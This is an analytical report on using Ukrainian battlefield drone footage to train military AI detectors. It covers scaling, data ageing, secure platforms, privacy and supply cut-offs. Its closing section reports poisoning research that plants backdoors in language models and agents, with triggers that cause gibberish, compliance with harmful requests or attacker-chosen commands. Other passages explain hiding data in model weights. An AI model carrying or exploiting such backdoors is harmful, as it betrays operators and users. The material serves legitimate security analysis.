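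Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen AI developers, drone makers and military insiders for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, and they consistently described the quality of Ukrainian footage as uneven. A National Guard developer who goes by "Walrus" said the difficulty was getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, rather than enough raw data. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, gave more credit to quantity and said the company's AI had trained on "millions" of videos.

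Whether more data helps can depend on the kind of mistakes in it. Random labelling errors partly cancel out as a collection grows, but consistent ones do not. If annotators always mistake a certain decoy for a real tank, doubling their output also doubles the number of mislabelled decoys.

### Diminishing returns

Even accurate and relevant data become less valuable as a collection grows. In many experiments, a model's error follows this pattern:

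error = floor + B/D^β

Here D is the amount of data, and researchers estimate B and β from experiments. The second term, the reducible error, shrinks as D grows. The floor is the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind engineers add, for example because a distant tank covers too few pixels to recognize. A model too small for its task also has a higher floor.

With β = 0.28, doubling the data cuts the reducible error by about 18% (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). Suppose a detector trained on 5 million frames misses 30 out of 100 vehicles, and would still miss 10 with unlimited data. Its reducible error is then 20 vehicles. Training on 10 million frames cuts the reducible error to 16.5, so the detector misses 26.5 vehicles. With 20 million frames it misses 23.6. The first 5 million extra frames reduce the misses by 3.5, and the next 10 million by only 2.9. To halve the original reducible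 error, engineers would need about 12 times as much data, or 60 million frames.

The 0.28 figure comes from language models and only illustrates the shape of the curve. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and measured how well they predicted text, a very different task from finding tanks. Even for language models, the estimate has changed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original calculation had stopped too early. Their exponent of 0.37 means a cut of about 22% per doubling. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted the same experiments again and got 0.34, or about 21%.

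More data also looks more useful if someone quotes the cut in reducible error rather than in total error. On Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, limited data adds a reducible error of about 0.2 to a language model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), on top of a floor of about 1.8. Doubling the data cuts the reducible error by 22% but the total by only about 2%, and a company selling data could truthfully advertise the larger figure.

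In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), Wickrema, Mace and colleagues tested for diminishing returns on satellite images, which are closer to what armies use. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They trained copies of one large model on six collections of different sizes, and total error fell by about 2% with each doubling of the data. Their exponent of 0.03 describes total error, so it is not comparable with 0.28. The evidence is thin because the estimate rests on only three of the six training runs, after the other three got stuck early.

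Wickrema and colleagues chose images that covered varied places, seasons, times of day and sensors, so the result does not measure the value of adding similar images, which would probably be lower. Their advice is to "expand diversity, not just volume". They also trained models of different sizes on the same images, and the largest did no better than the smallest, despite having about 20 times as many parameters. This is some evidence that the data limited the models' performance, although the larger models may instead have needed longer training.

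Sharper images can help when more images would not. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) cites tests in which a detector's score on satellite images, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.53 to 0.11 as the ground covered by each pixel grew from 30 centimetres to 4.8 metres across. According to Stepanenko, a Ukrainian manufacturer reported a similar limit in 2025, saying that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. An army with that problem should probably buy better cameras before it buys more images.

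### Training for one war and fighting another

The formula for diminishing returns assumes that the training data resemble what the model will see in use. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose an army trains a vehicle detector on 5 million frames, 95% of which show ground without snow. The detector misses 20% of vehicles on snow-free ground and 60% in snow. It then misses 22% of vehicles on a test set with the same mix (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60%), but 60% in an Arctic winter.

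If the army doubles its archive without changing the mix, it pays for 5 million new frames, of which 250,000 show snow. It could instead film only 250,000 snow frames and label a twentieth as many.

A fairly small change in the images can make a model perform poorly. *You Only Look Twice* (2018), a study of object detection in satellite images, found that a car-detection model trained on images with 30-centimetre pixels did poorly on copies of those images at other resolutions. A drone that flies higher than the ones that filmed its training data may have the same problem. Training a separate model for each resolution worked well until the cars became tiny. The models scored 0.92 when a car was 20 pixels long and only about 5% lower at 5 pixels, but 0.27 at a single pixel.

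Ukrainian footage would probably be of limited use in a war at sea. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the contents of its archive, but no ships. A naval model has to distinguish ships against waves and glare, often from much farther away or by radar. Pictures of Shahed drones would be more useful, because a Shahed in flight looks much the same over water as over land.

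An Arctic land war would be an intermediate case, because many of the Russian vehicles would be the same but the ground, light and camouflage would differ. According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, the Avengers software can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but the site gives no success rates for these conditions. These conclusions are inferred from what the pictures contain, and an ally would have to test the models on its own ships or in its own snowy conditions to know whether they work there.

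Conditions also vary within Ukraine. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detecting a Shahed at long range is a different task from tracking a small quadcopter 200 metres away, and that tracking with a thermal camera at night differs from tracking in daylight. Each of these tasks needs its own training and testing.

Britain will face this problem if it goes ahead with using Ukrainian data. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain is considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026). British cameras and drones may produce different images, so good results on Ukrainian test frames would not be enough to show that the AI works with British equipment.

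### How battlefield data age

A model can also become outdated on the same front it was trained for, as Russia's new tank cages showed. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage is "the constant updating of data". Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025) that it adds thousands of videos to its dataset every day and that a dedicated team annotates them.

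Updating a data archive can matter more than its size. Suppose an army labels 2 million frames a year, and each frame loses half its training value every year. This year's frames count as 2 million fresh ones, last year's as 1 million, and those from the year before as 500,000. However long the army collects, the total never exceeds the equivalent of 4 million fresh frames. A rival that starts from nothing and works at the same pace has the equivalent of 2 million after one year and 3.5 million after three. By then it has almost caught up, although the first army's archive may contain many times more frames.

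Real data age less evenly. A tank's hull keeps its shape for decades, while its camouflage or a drone's radio signals can change within weeks. Old footage can become useful again if the enemy takes old vehicles out of storage, so deleting it would be a mistake. The arithmetic still weakens the idea that data can be stockpiled like oil. Because data age, a continuing supply gives its owner more bargaining power than a fixed archive does.

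Fresh data help only if engineers retrain their models. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, complained that the department tended to "ship and forget models", according to AFCEA, a defence technology association. Retraining takes work even when the footage is ready, because learning to recognise new vehicles can make a model worse at recognising old ones. Engineers have to test it on both before sending it back to the front.

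### What synthetic data can replace

When real footage is scarce, engineers can make synthetic images. They might build a three-dimensional computer model of a tank, place it in an artificial snowfield and produce pictures from thousands of angles. Each label is exact and costs almost nothing, because the computer already has the tank's position. Such images could be useful for vehicles that few people have filmed and for places where no ally has recently fought.

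Altering real images is simpler. In *You Only Look Twice*, the researchers blurred sharp satellite images with labelled cars to create training sets at 12 lower resolutions. Blurry images are hard to label accurately, so these sets probably had better labels than real low-resolution images would have had. Software can also add detail. In the satellite tests that *When Bigger is Worse* cites, sharpening images from 30 to 15 centimetres a pixel improved detection scores by 13% to 36%.

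Synthetic data cannot include facts that its makers don't know. If a Russian crew welds a new kind of cage onto its tank, the simulated tank will not have one until somebody has seen the real one. Synthetic images also depend on the designers' guesses about how dust, heat and a cheap lens affect a picture, and a model trained on them learns any errors in those guesses. American and other Western developers also train on footage of mock-up targets, which has a similar weakness because a mock-up can only be as accurate as its builders' knowledge of the original.

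Synthetic data also cannot replace a real-world test set. A detector trained and tested in the same simulation might find 95% of the tanks there but far fewer at the front. Engineers would have no warning of this unless they tested the detector on real footage that they had kept out of training.

CSET thought in 2020 that new techniques might make large real-world collections less important, but considered their military value unclear. The Batch mentions few-shot learning alongside synthetic data. In few-shot learning, a model already trained on broad data learns a new category from a handful of examples. This would be most useful in the first days after a new vehicle appears. It reduces the need for pictures of that vehicle, but the broad training still takes a lot of data.

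### Chinese firms with government data

The best evidence that privileged data help comes from outside the armed forces. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. Firms that work for the police or other public security agencies can gain access to street surveillance video that they could not otherwise get. But better firms may win more contracts, so comparing firms with and without government work would be misleading.

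Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms that had all won public security contracts. Some firms' first such contract came from an area with many high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident, while others' came from an area with few. The economists combined government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019 with the official register of new software. They measured how each firm's output changed after its contract, then compared the changes in the data-rich and data-poor groups.

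Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-poor one, an increase of 20.2% on the level before the contract. It also led to 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded on average, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. Adjusting for age, funding and earlier output did not change the result much.

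The study counts products but does not measure their accuracy. It also estimates each firm's access to data from the number of cameras in the area, because the economists could not observe what data a firm received. Access to more data was only part of the benefit of a contract. Firms with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, though some of that increase may have been ordinary growth.

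The study is still good evidence that scarce data help companies when the data suit the task. A firm that learns to recognise faces on a street can use much of the same software in a shop, but a firm with footage of tanks would find it harder to build a product that recognises warships.

### What Ukraine's figures measure

Ukraine's figures are more directly about war but harder to interpret. In 2025 the defence ministry reported more than 50,000 video streams a month from fixed-wing drones. That year, in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, it also gave a detection rate of 70% and a detection time of 2.2 seconds. By August 2026 its detector was processing more than 100,000 streams a month from drones in general and finding 70% of targets. The number of streams appears to have doubled while the detection rate stayed the same.

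Extra data may still have been helping while the figure stayed at 70%, because the task may have become harder. In October 2025 the 70% referred to "unique equipment units", and work on detection at night was still under way, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). The August 2026 announcement refers to all enemy targets, by day and by night. If the detector now finds 70% of that larger, harder set, it has improved. But another ministry article, *Smart weapons*, applies the 70% only to equipment in Delta's video streams and repeats the old time of 2.2 seconds, so the ministry may be restating an old result in new words.

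The number of streams measures how widely the army uses the detector, not how many of those videos engineers later labelled and used for training.

The 70% detection rate is hard to judge without a false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 Russian vehicles appear in the video and the detector finds 700. If it also marks 70 bushes as vehicles, 91% of its alerts are correct. If it marks 700 bushes, only 50% are correct. The detection rate is 70% in both cases, and engineers could raise it by lowering the threshold for an alert and accepting more false alarms.

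The total of 1,000 is also uncertain, because it includes only the vehicles that annotators found. If the detector and the annotators both missed another 200 well-hidden vehicles, the true detection rate would be 700 out of 1,200, or 58%. The ministry also gives a single figure for very different targets, although a detector could find most tanks and miss most infantry.

Some of the ministry's other figures measure speed or activity. AI can save analysts up to 90% of the time spent searching photos and video for enemy positions, according to InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* (2026). This is a substantial benefit even if the detector misses some targets, because analysts can use the time to check its alerts. An earlier announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, reported the number of detections but not how many were correct.

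Recorded hits by drones also rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). Specialists check video of the strikes, and the results help engineers and AI systems learn what works. But a hit does not always destroy its target, and the increase could come from more drones or better pilots as well as better AI.

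The growth in Ukrainian forces' use of AI shows that they find it useful. In June 2025 Stepanenko found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Ukrainian units now use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to the ministry. Data from the front helped to build some of these systems, but so did engineers, cheap chips and quick feedback from soldiers.

None of the figures isolates the effect of the data. To measure it, the ministry could train the same model on 1 million, 2.5 million and 5 million frames, then test all three versions on footage recorded later, counting false alarms as well as missed targets. If the third version did little better than the second, the ministry could spend less on labelling similar frames and more on filming what the model still gets wrong. An ally could test the same three versions on its own footage from the places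 where it expects to fight, to see how much of the improvement carries over.

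## Can a country rely on data that another country or company holds?

An ally can test models on frames from Ukrainian drones only if Ukraine allows it. Ukraine has reason to be careful, because a leaked archive would show Russia which of its vehicles the drones have filmed, and how well. The ally also takes a risk if its detectors depend on footage held in Kyiv or on a company's servers, because someone else can cut off the supply or decide what it may be used for.

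Ukraine tries to prevent leaks by letting developers use data without receiving them. It has two secure training platforms, Avengers Labs and Brave1 Dataroom, which hold different data and admit different users.

### Avengers Labs

The defence ministry's technology centre, which also built Delta, developed Avengers Labs. Besides the 5 million annotated frames, the platform holds sensor data covering more than 6 million object detections, according to YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026). The images come from daylight and thermal cameras.

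A company that wants access first applies to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which says the company must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there and no sanctions against it. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, sets out the other rules, which the government adopted in March 2026. The ministry has 30 days to review an application. It then signs an agreement that fixes where and for how long the company may use the platform, how the ministry will monitor it and whether it pays. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. Foreign defence ministries can join under separate agreements, and exports of military goods under the scheme need a permit from Ukraine's export control service. In September the ministry expected this step to take a few weeks for the British firms.

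Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that once developers are inside, they hand over their training and validation code and the platform runs it for them. The training code adjusts the model's parameters, θ, and the validation code measures how well the model does on frames kept out of training. The frames and labels stay on the platform, and the rules forbid any direct access that would let a user extract, copy or transfer them.

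The trained model and its test scores presumably leave Kyiv. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Denmark may use the results to develop defence systems, which would be difficult if the model had to stay there. The ministry has not explained publicly how it checks a model before releasing it. Error messages can also leak data, because a developer whose code crashes needs to see the message, and it can include a piece of the data that caused the crash.

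A dishonest developer could also try to smuggle frames out inside the model. In 2017 the computer scientists Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that malicious training code can hide training examples in the parameters of a model that otherwise works normally. The model's size limits how much can be stolen. A small detector with 10 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes. If a compressed frame takes up 100 kilobytes, the whole archive is 500 gigabytes, and the detector could hold only 400 frames even if it stored nothing else. The platform can therefore protect the archive as a whole much better than it can protect any particular frame. Reviewers should be suspicious of a drone detector with a billion parameters, because a larger model can hide more frames.

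Myronenko said that the platform follows NIST's security guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Because the ministry also anonymises and delays the data, a leaked frame would be less likely to endanger troops. More than 30 Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs, and three products tested there are in combat use, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* (2026). Developers can evidently make useful products without holding the data, though this is not evidence that no data has leaked.

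### Brave1 Dataroom

The Dataroom opened on 21 January 2026. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, created it with several state bodies and the American data analysis company Palantir. The Dataroom uses Palantir's software and holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Developers use these images to build interceptor drones that can find and destroy a target on their own.

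The Dataroom has more users than Avengers Labs but a narrower purpose. On both platforms, developers pass a security check and then train and test their models inside the platform. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom by 11 June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Foreign companies did not have access, at least at the launch, and Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that the main reason was the sensitivity of the data. The British and Danish agreements concern Avengers Labs.

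### How a trained model can reveal its data

Even an honest developer takes some information out, because the frames have shaped the model's parameters. Training reduces a model's error on the frames it learns from, so the model is often more confident about them than about similar frames it has never processed. Someone who has a frame and can query the model may therefore be able to tell whether the frame was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference.

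Some models reproduce their training data. In a study first released in 2020, Carlini and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 generate text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Some contained names and phone numbers. A vehicle detector should reveal much less, because it produces boxes and scores instead of text or pictures. A language model that an army has trained on intelligence reports is a more serious risk.

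Models are most likely to memorise unusual examples. A detector can learn what ordinary tanks have in common from thousands of frames, but if only one frame shows a new jamming vehicle, memorising that frame's details may be the easiest way to reduce the training error on it. Unusual frames are often the ones an army most wants to keep secret.

### Federated learning

Federated learning goes further than Ukraine's platforms by leaving each party's data on its own computers. A coordinator sends every party the same model. Each party trains it on its own data and returns the new parameters, and the coordinator averages them:

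θ = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + nₖθₖ) / n

θᵢ is party i's version of the model, nᵢ is the number of examples it trained on and n is the total. If Estonia and Germany have 100,000 images each and Poland has 200,000, the Polish version gets half the weight. The coordinator sends out the average and the parties train again from there, often for hundreds of rounds.

In federated learning, the images stay with their holder, but the model updates it shares can reveal them. For example, a simple model might give an image x the score s = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a single number. In one training step on one image, the weights change in proportion to (∂L/∂s)x, where L is the training loss, and b changes in proportion to ∂L/∂s. Dividing the change in the weights by the change in b gives x, every pixel of the original image. Real updates combine many images and many steps, which makes recovering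 one image much harder, but federated learning alone doesn't rule it out.

Allies could hide their individual updates by splitting the numbers, as they could with their vehicle counts, but this would again make false contributions harder to spot. Every member would still receive the finished model, which, like any other model, can reveal its training data.

Training separate versions of a model and averaging them can also reduce accuracy. If Finland's images all show snow and Greece's all show dry hillsides, the two countries' versions can diverge, and their average may do worse than a model trained on all the images together. Members also can't check each other's labels, so they might not notice if Spain labels a vehicle a "tank" and Poland labels the same type an infantry fighting vehicle.

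Federated learning suits allies who each have a substantial archive. It would do little for a British start-up with no combat footage of its own to train on. For that company, it makes more sense to send its code to run where Ukraine holds its data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one record. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible resulting models,

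Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε (epsilon), apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The guarantee holds regardless of what else the attacker knows or how much computing power they have.

Suppose a Russian analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Ukraine trained its detector on a particular frame. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise the analyst's confidence to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99.97% if ε is 8, a value that researchers often use. Real attacks usually achieve much less than these limits allow, so a model trained with ε = 8 may still be fairly safe, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

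To train this way, engineers cap how much each example can change the parameters in a single step, then add random noise to the combined change. The noise hides individual examples, but also some of what the model should learn. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their model identified 98.3% of digits correctly without protection, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5, the strongest protection of the three. That protection made errors almost six times as common, even though recognizing digits is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning.

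Later work reduced the loss of accuracy. In 2022 De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 86.7% accuracy with ε = 8 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This was 4.3 points below the best unprotected result at the time. But they protected only the fine-tuning, after the model had trained on a huge collection of other images without protection. An army that kept its AI apart from outside data and trained a model from scratch on secret images would probably lose more accuracy to the noise.

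Differential privacy protects individual records, but a secret in a video may appear in many of them. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second contains 300 nearly identical frames, so protecting each frame at ε = 0.01 guarantees only ε = 3 for the clip, which is much weaker. Engineers can treat a whole flight as one record, but they then need to add more noise. Differential privacy is also not meant to hide patterns that many flights share, such as how Russian crews usually camouflage a howitzer, because the model is supposed to learn those patterns.

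The noise reduces accuracy most for rare categories, which have few examples to outweigh it. For most of Ukraine's frames, which are already anonymised and delayed, the protection is probably not worth the missed vehicles. It makes more sense for a small set of images from a secret sensor, although the noise also reduces accuracy most on those images.

### Controlling where a model goes next

Governments can also restrict a model after it leaves the platform. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms, explains that export controls can cover training data and trained models that are specially designed or required for a controlled military item. A labelled dataset of Russian tanks is easier to classify as controlled than a general learning algorithm. Enforcement is difficult because nothing physical crosses a border, so authorities may need audits and digital forensics to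 prove a violation.

British law has similar rules, according to *AI and Intellectual Property*, a guide from the barristers' chambers 3PB. Under them, a model's parameters count as technology, and emailing controlled technology or giving someone remote access to it can count as an export. A British company that trained a detector on Avengers Labs might therefore need British permission to sell it to Poland, as well as Ukraine's consent under the access agreement.

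The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which Burnham and Zelenskyy signed in August, allows the two countries to extend the results of their partnership to trusted allies by mutual agreement. It also states that it creates no legally binding obligations. The declaration would therefore give Britain no legal claim if Ukraine closed the platform to it, although the separate access agreements might.

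### The American suspension of March 2025

Ukraine has itself been subject to such a decision. On 28 February 2025 Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled in front of cameras in the White House, and on 3 March Trump paused American military aid. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. Accounts at the time differed on whether the pause covered only information for Ukrainian attacks or also warnings of Russian ones.

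On 7 March Maxar, the American company now called Vantor, said that the US government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that distributes Maxar's commercial satellite images. The United States could suspend the accounts because it had licensed the images Ukraine was using. Maxar had not decided to stop selling to Ukraine. It added that each customer decides how to share its data, which suggests that a country with its own contract would have kept its access.

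On 11 March, after talks with Ukraine in Saudi Arabia, the United States agreed to lift the pause on intelligence sharing immediately and to resume military aid. The suspension had lasted about a week.

Ukraine had some substitutes for American intelligence. The French defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said on 6 March that France was still sharing its own intelligence. Ukraine also had radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE, because a Ukrainian charity had bought the country's armed forces the use of a satellite in 2022. But the Daily Mail reported that Washington had told Britain not to pass on American intelligence, which originator control allowed Washington to do. An ally's archive is therefore a poor backup if much of it came from the country that has cut off the supply. Europe also had no equivalent of the American satellites that detect missile launches.

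The effects of the pause are hard to measure. Ukrainian officers told Time magazine that it had caused deaths and hurt their forces most in Russia's Kursk region, where they held territory. Russia launched a major attack there the same week and announced the recapture of Sudzha, the main town, on 13 March. But the Ukrainian position was already deteriorating, because Russian drones had been attacking its main supply road for weeks. The pause may well have made the defeat faster or increased Ukrainian losses, but many other causes contributed.

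### Threats and cut-offs in 2026

The United States renewed the threat in October 2026, warning Ukraine and its European allies that it might suspend intelligence unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites, according to a CNN report of 12 October cited in *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). Two days later Ukrainian officials said that some important intelligence appeared to have stopped (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Ukraine also complained that limits on Starlink's speed and reliability were weakening its defences.

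Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that there had been any pause, according to *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (Euronews, 2026). *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) notes that, unlike in 2025, no official report confirmed a cut in intelligence for military missions. On several nights, however, ballistic missiles hit before the air raid alerts sounded. The late alerts could mean that the United States had cut its warnings or that a slow connection had delayed them. Ukraine would need a different remedy in each case, because another source of intelligence wouldn't fix a slow connection.

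A case in June affected many more countries, though it concerned finished models rather than data. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Ten days earlier, the Trump administration had set up a voluntary scheme for cooperating with companies on the release of advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

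On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after nearly three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) called the American approach volatile. Allied users had done nothing to provoke the order, which makes the case more worrying for them than a threat arising from a dispute with one government.

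Sellers can also restrict access for their own reasons or at a government's request, as when a satellite company limited its images of the Middle East in February. The American cases show that a close ally can cut off access within days and restore it almost as quickly, but not that allies do this often. The United States supplied Ukraine with intelligence for most of the war. A country that refused all foreign data because of these interruptions would give up much more than it had lost during them.

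### Losing a feed, a model or new training data

The harm from an interruption depends on which data stops arriving. When a live feed stops, the harm is immediate. A commander without today's satellite images cannot use last month's to find a column of trucks that left this morning, and a warning of a missile launch is useless if it arrives after the missile.

Losing access to training data does harm more slowly, because a model already trained keeps working. The detector in the earlier example finds 80 out of 100 Russian vehicles when new and 60 a year later. If its performance declines steadily, it finds about 0.4 fewer vehicles per 100 after a week without new frames and five fewer after three months. A country that lost access to Ukrainian frames would therefore have time to negotiate, find another supplier or film its own.

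The decline can be sudden. If Russia introduces a new type of attack drone, an interceptor's model may fail against it at once, and the army would need new images within days. Losing access to the data at that moment would do far more damage than one would expect from the average decline. An ally can reduce the risk by keeping its own cameras, annotators and test set ready, even if it normally relies on Ukraine's.

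A trained model keeps working only if the user has a copy. Customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A detector stored on a drone's chip would keep working, but the law may still limit its use, because Ukraine's access agreements cover a fixed period and territory. A foreign company should find out before it starts training whether it may keep using and selling the model after the agreement ends.

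The Surrey researchers Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion about general models in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They advise Britain to run advanced models on local computers instead of trying to build its own, and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments as well as with companies. A local copy protects against a sudden shutdown, but its owner still depends on the developer for improvements. A guarantee from another government is worth having but may not hold, since the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025 even though the two countries were partners.

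A second supplier helps less if the same government controls access to both. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Americans' use of Chinese open models, whose parameters anyone can download. If it asked its allies to do the same, they could lose their main alternative to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn Washington that unreliable access encourages others to build their own versions, as Europe did with its Galileo satellites because the United States might have denied it GPS.

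### Depending on a vendor

When a company hosts a state's data, the state needs to know separately who owns the raw footage, the labels and the trained models. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) reports that the public announcements about Ukraine's Dataroom do not state who owns its datasets, or whether Palantir can access them or use them elsewhere. In 2020 Palantir wrote that it does "not and cannot reuse or transfer" its clients' data for its own purposes. That is reassuring as a general policy, but only the contract can settle what applies to the Dataroom. Valerii Markus, a Ukrainian serviceman, has publicly asked what Ukraine receives for making combat data available.

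A state can rely on data it owns only if it can also move them to another system. If Ukraine wanted to leave Palantir, it would need the images, the labels in a format that other software can read, and the records of who labelled what. Developers might also have to rewrite training code that relied on Palantir's tools. A ministry can test whether its data are portable by moving a small dataset to another system once a year and retraining one model there. If the new model performs much worse, the transfer left out something important.

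Avengers Labs probably depends less on a foreign vendor because the ministry's own centre built it. The June order shows that Washington can restrict an American company's live service, so it could conceivably restrict Palantir's. The Dataroom might then stop working, depending on where the software runs and whether it needs regular permission or updates from Palantir. The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic shows that changing suppliers takes months, even for a rich customer with several alternatives.

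Inspecting data is harder to arrange than owning or moving it. Buyers of commercial foundation models usually cannot examine the training data, and neither can partners on Avengers Labs, because the rules that stop partners from copying frames also limit what they can check. A British firm can measure its model's score on Ukrainian test frames, but it may not be able to find out whether those frames are typical, who labelled them or whether one vehicle appears in thousands of nearly identical pictures.

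Ukraine could give partners a fuller description of the data without handing over the archive. It could publish counts by vehicle, season, camera and month, and release a few thousand harmless frames with their labels. For more sensitive material, cleared inspectors from the partner country could examine a random sample inside the platform. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 mistakes, enough to reveal a general problem with quality. But if a problem were confined to 50 frames out of 5 million, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

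## How easily can open or shared data be poisoned?

A random inspection would probably miss 50 bad frames among 5 million, but this matters only if so few frames can change what a model does. The number needed depends largely on the attacker's aim. Making a detector worse at everything usually requires poisoning a large share of its training data, while planting a backdoor may take only a few hundred examples. The attacker also has to get those examples into the data. Anyone can do this if the data includes public comments on news articles, but very few people can change the labels in the Ukrainian ministry's archive.

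### A fixed number or a fixed share

Suppose an attacker wants the drone detector to report tanks as trucks. Among training frames that look much the same, m carry the false label "truck" and c carry the correct label "tank". With the usual training penalties, the model does best if its score for "truck" is about

m / (m + c)

If 100 out of 10,000 similar frames are false, the score is 1% and the model still reports a tank. More than half of those frames must be false for the attack to work, so every genuine frame the army adds makes the attack harder.

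An attacker can avoid this problem with a backdoor. If the false frames all show tanks with a painted mark that appears nowhere else in the data, no honest frame pairs the mark with the right label. For marked tanks, c is therefore zero however large the archive is, and the score for "truck" can approach 100%. The attacker still needs enough marked frames for the model to learn to associate the mark with "truck", and researchers disagree about whether that number grows with the size of the dataset.

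Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

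Fine-tuning, which is how most armies would adapt a model, followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

If an attacker has to control a fixed share of the data, a bigger dataset is safer. A share of 0.01% is 500 frames in an archive of 5 million and 5,000 in an archive of 50 million. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned frames, such as 250, a bigger dataset gives no protection. It may even be riskier, because it usually draws on more sources and so gives the attacker more places to insert them. Allies who pool their data to get a better model could therefore make a backdoor easier to plant.

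Later work shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger would make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They poisoned only the initial training text, then trained each model further on clean data to turn it into an agent. The attack never worked in the five runs with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, they tried each test request 32 times, and the attack worked at least once on no more than 1.4% of the requests.

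The attack became reliable only when poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. At that level, a trigger made of ordinary text that users might type anyway worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests to the largest model, and on about half of single tries. The figure for a rare string of characters was 10.5%.

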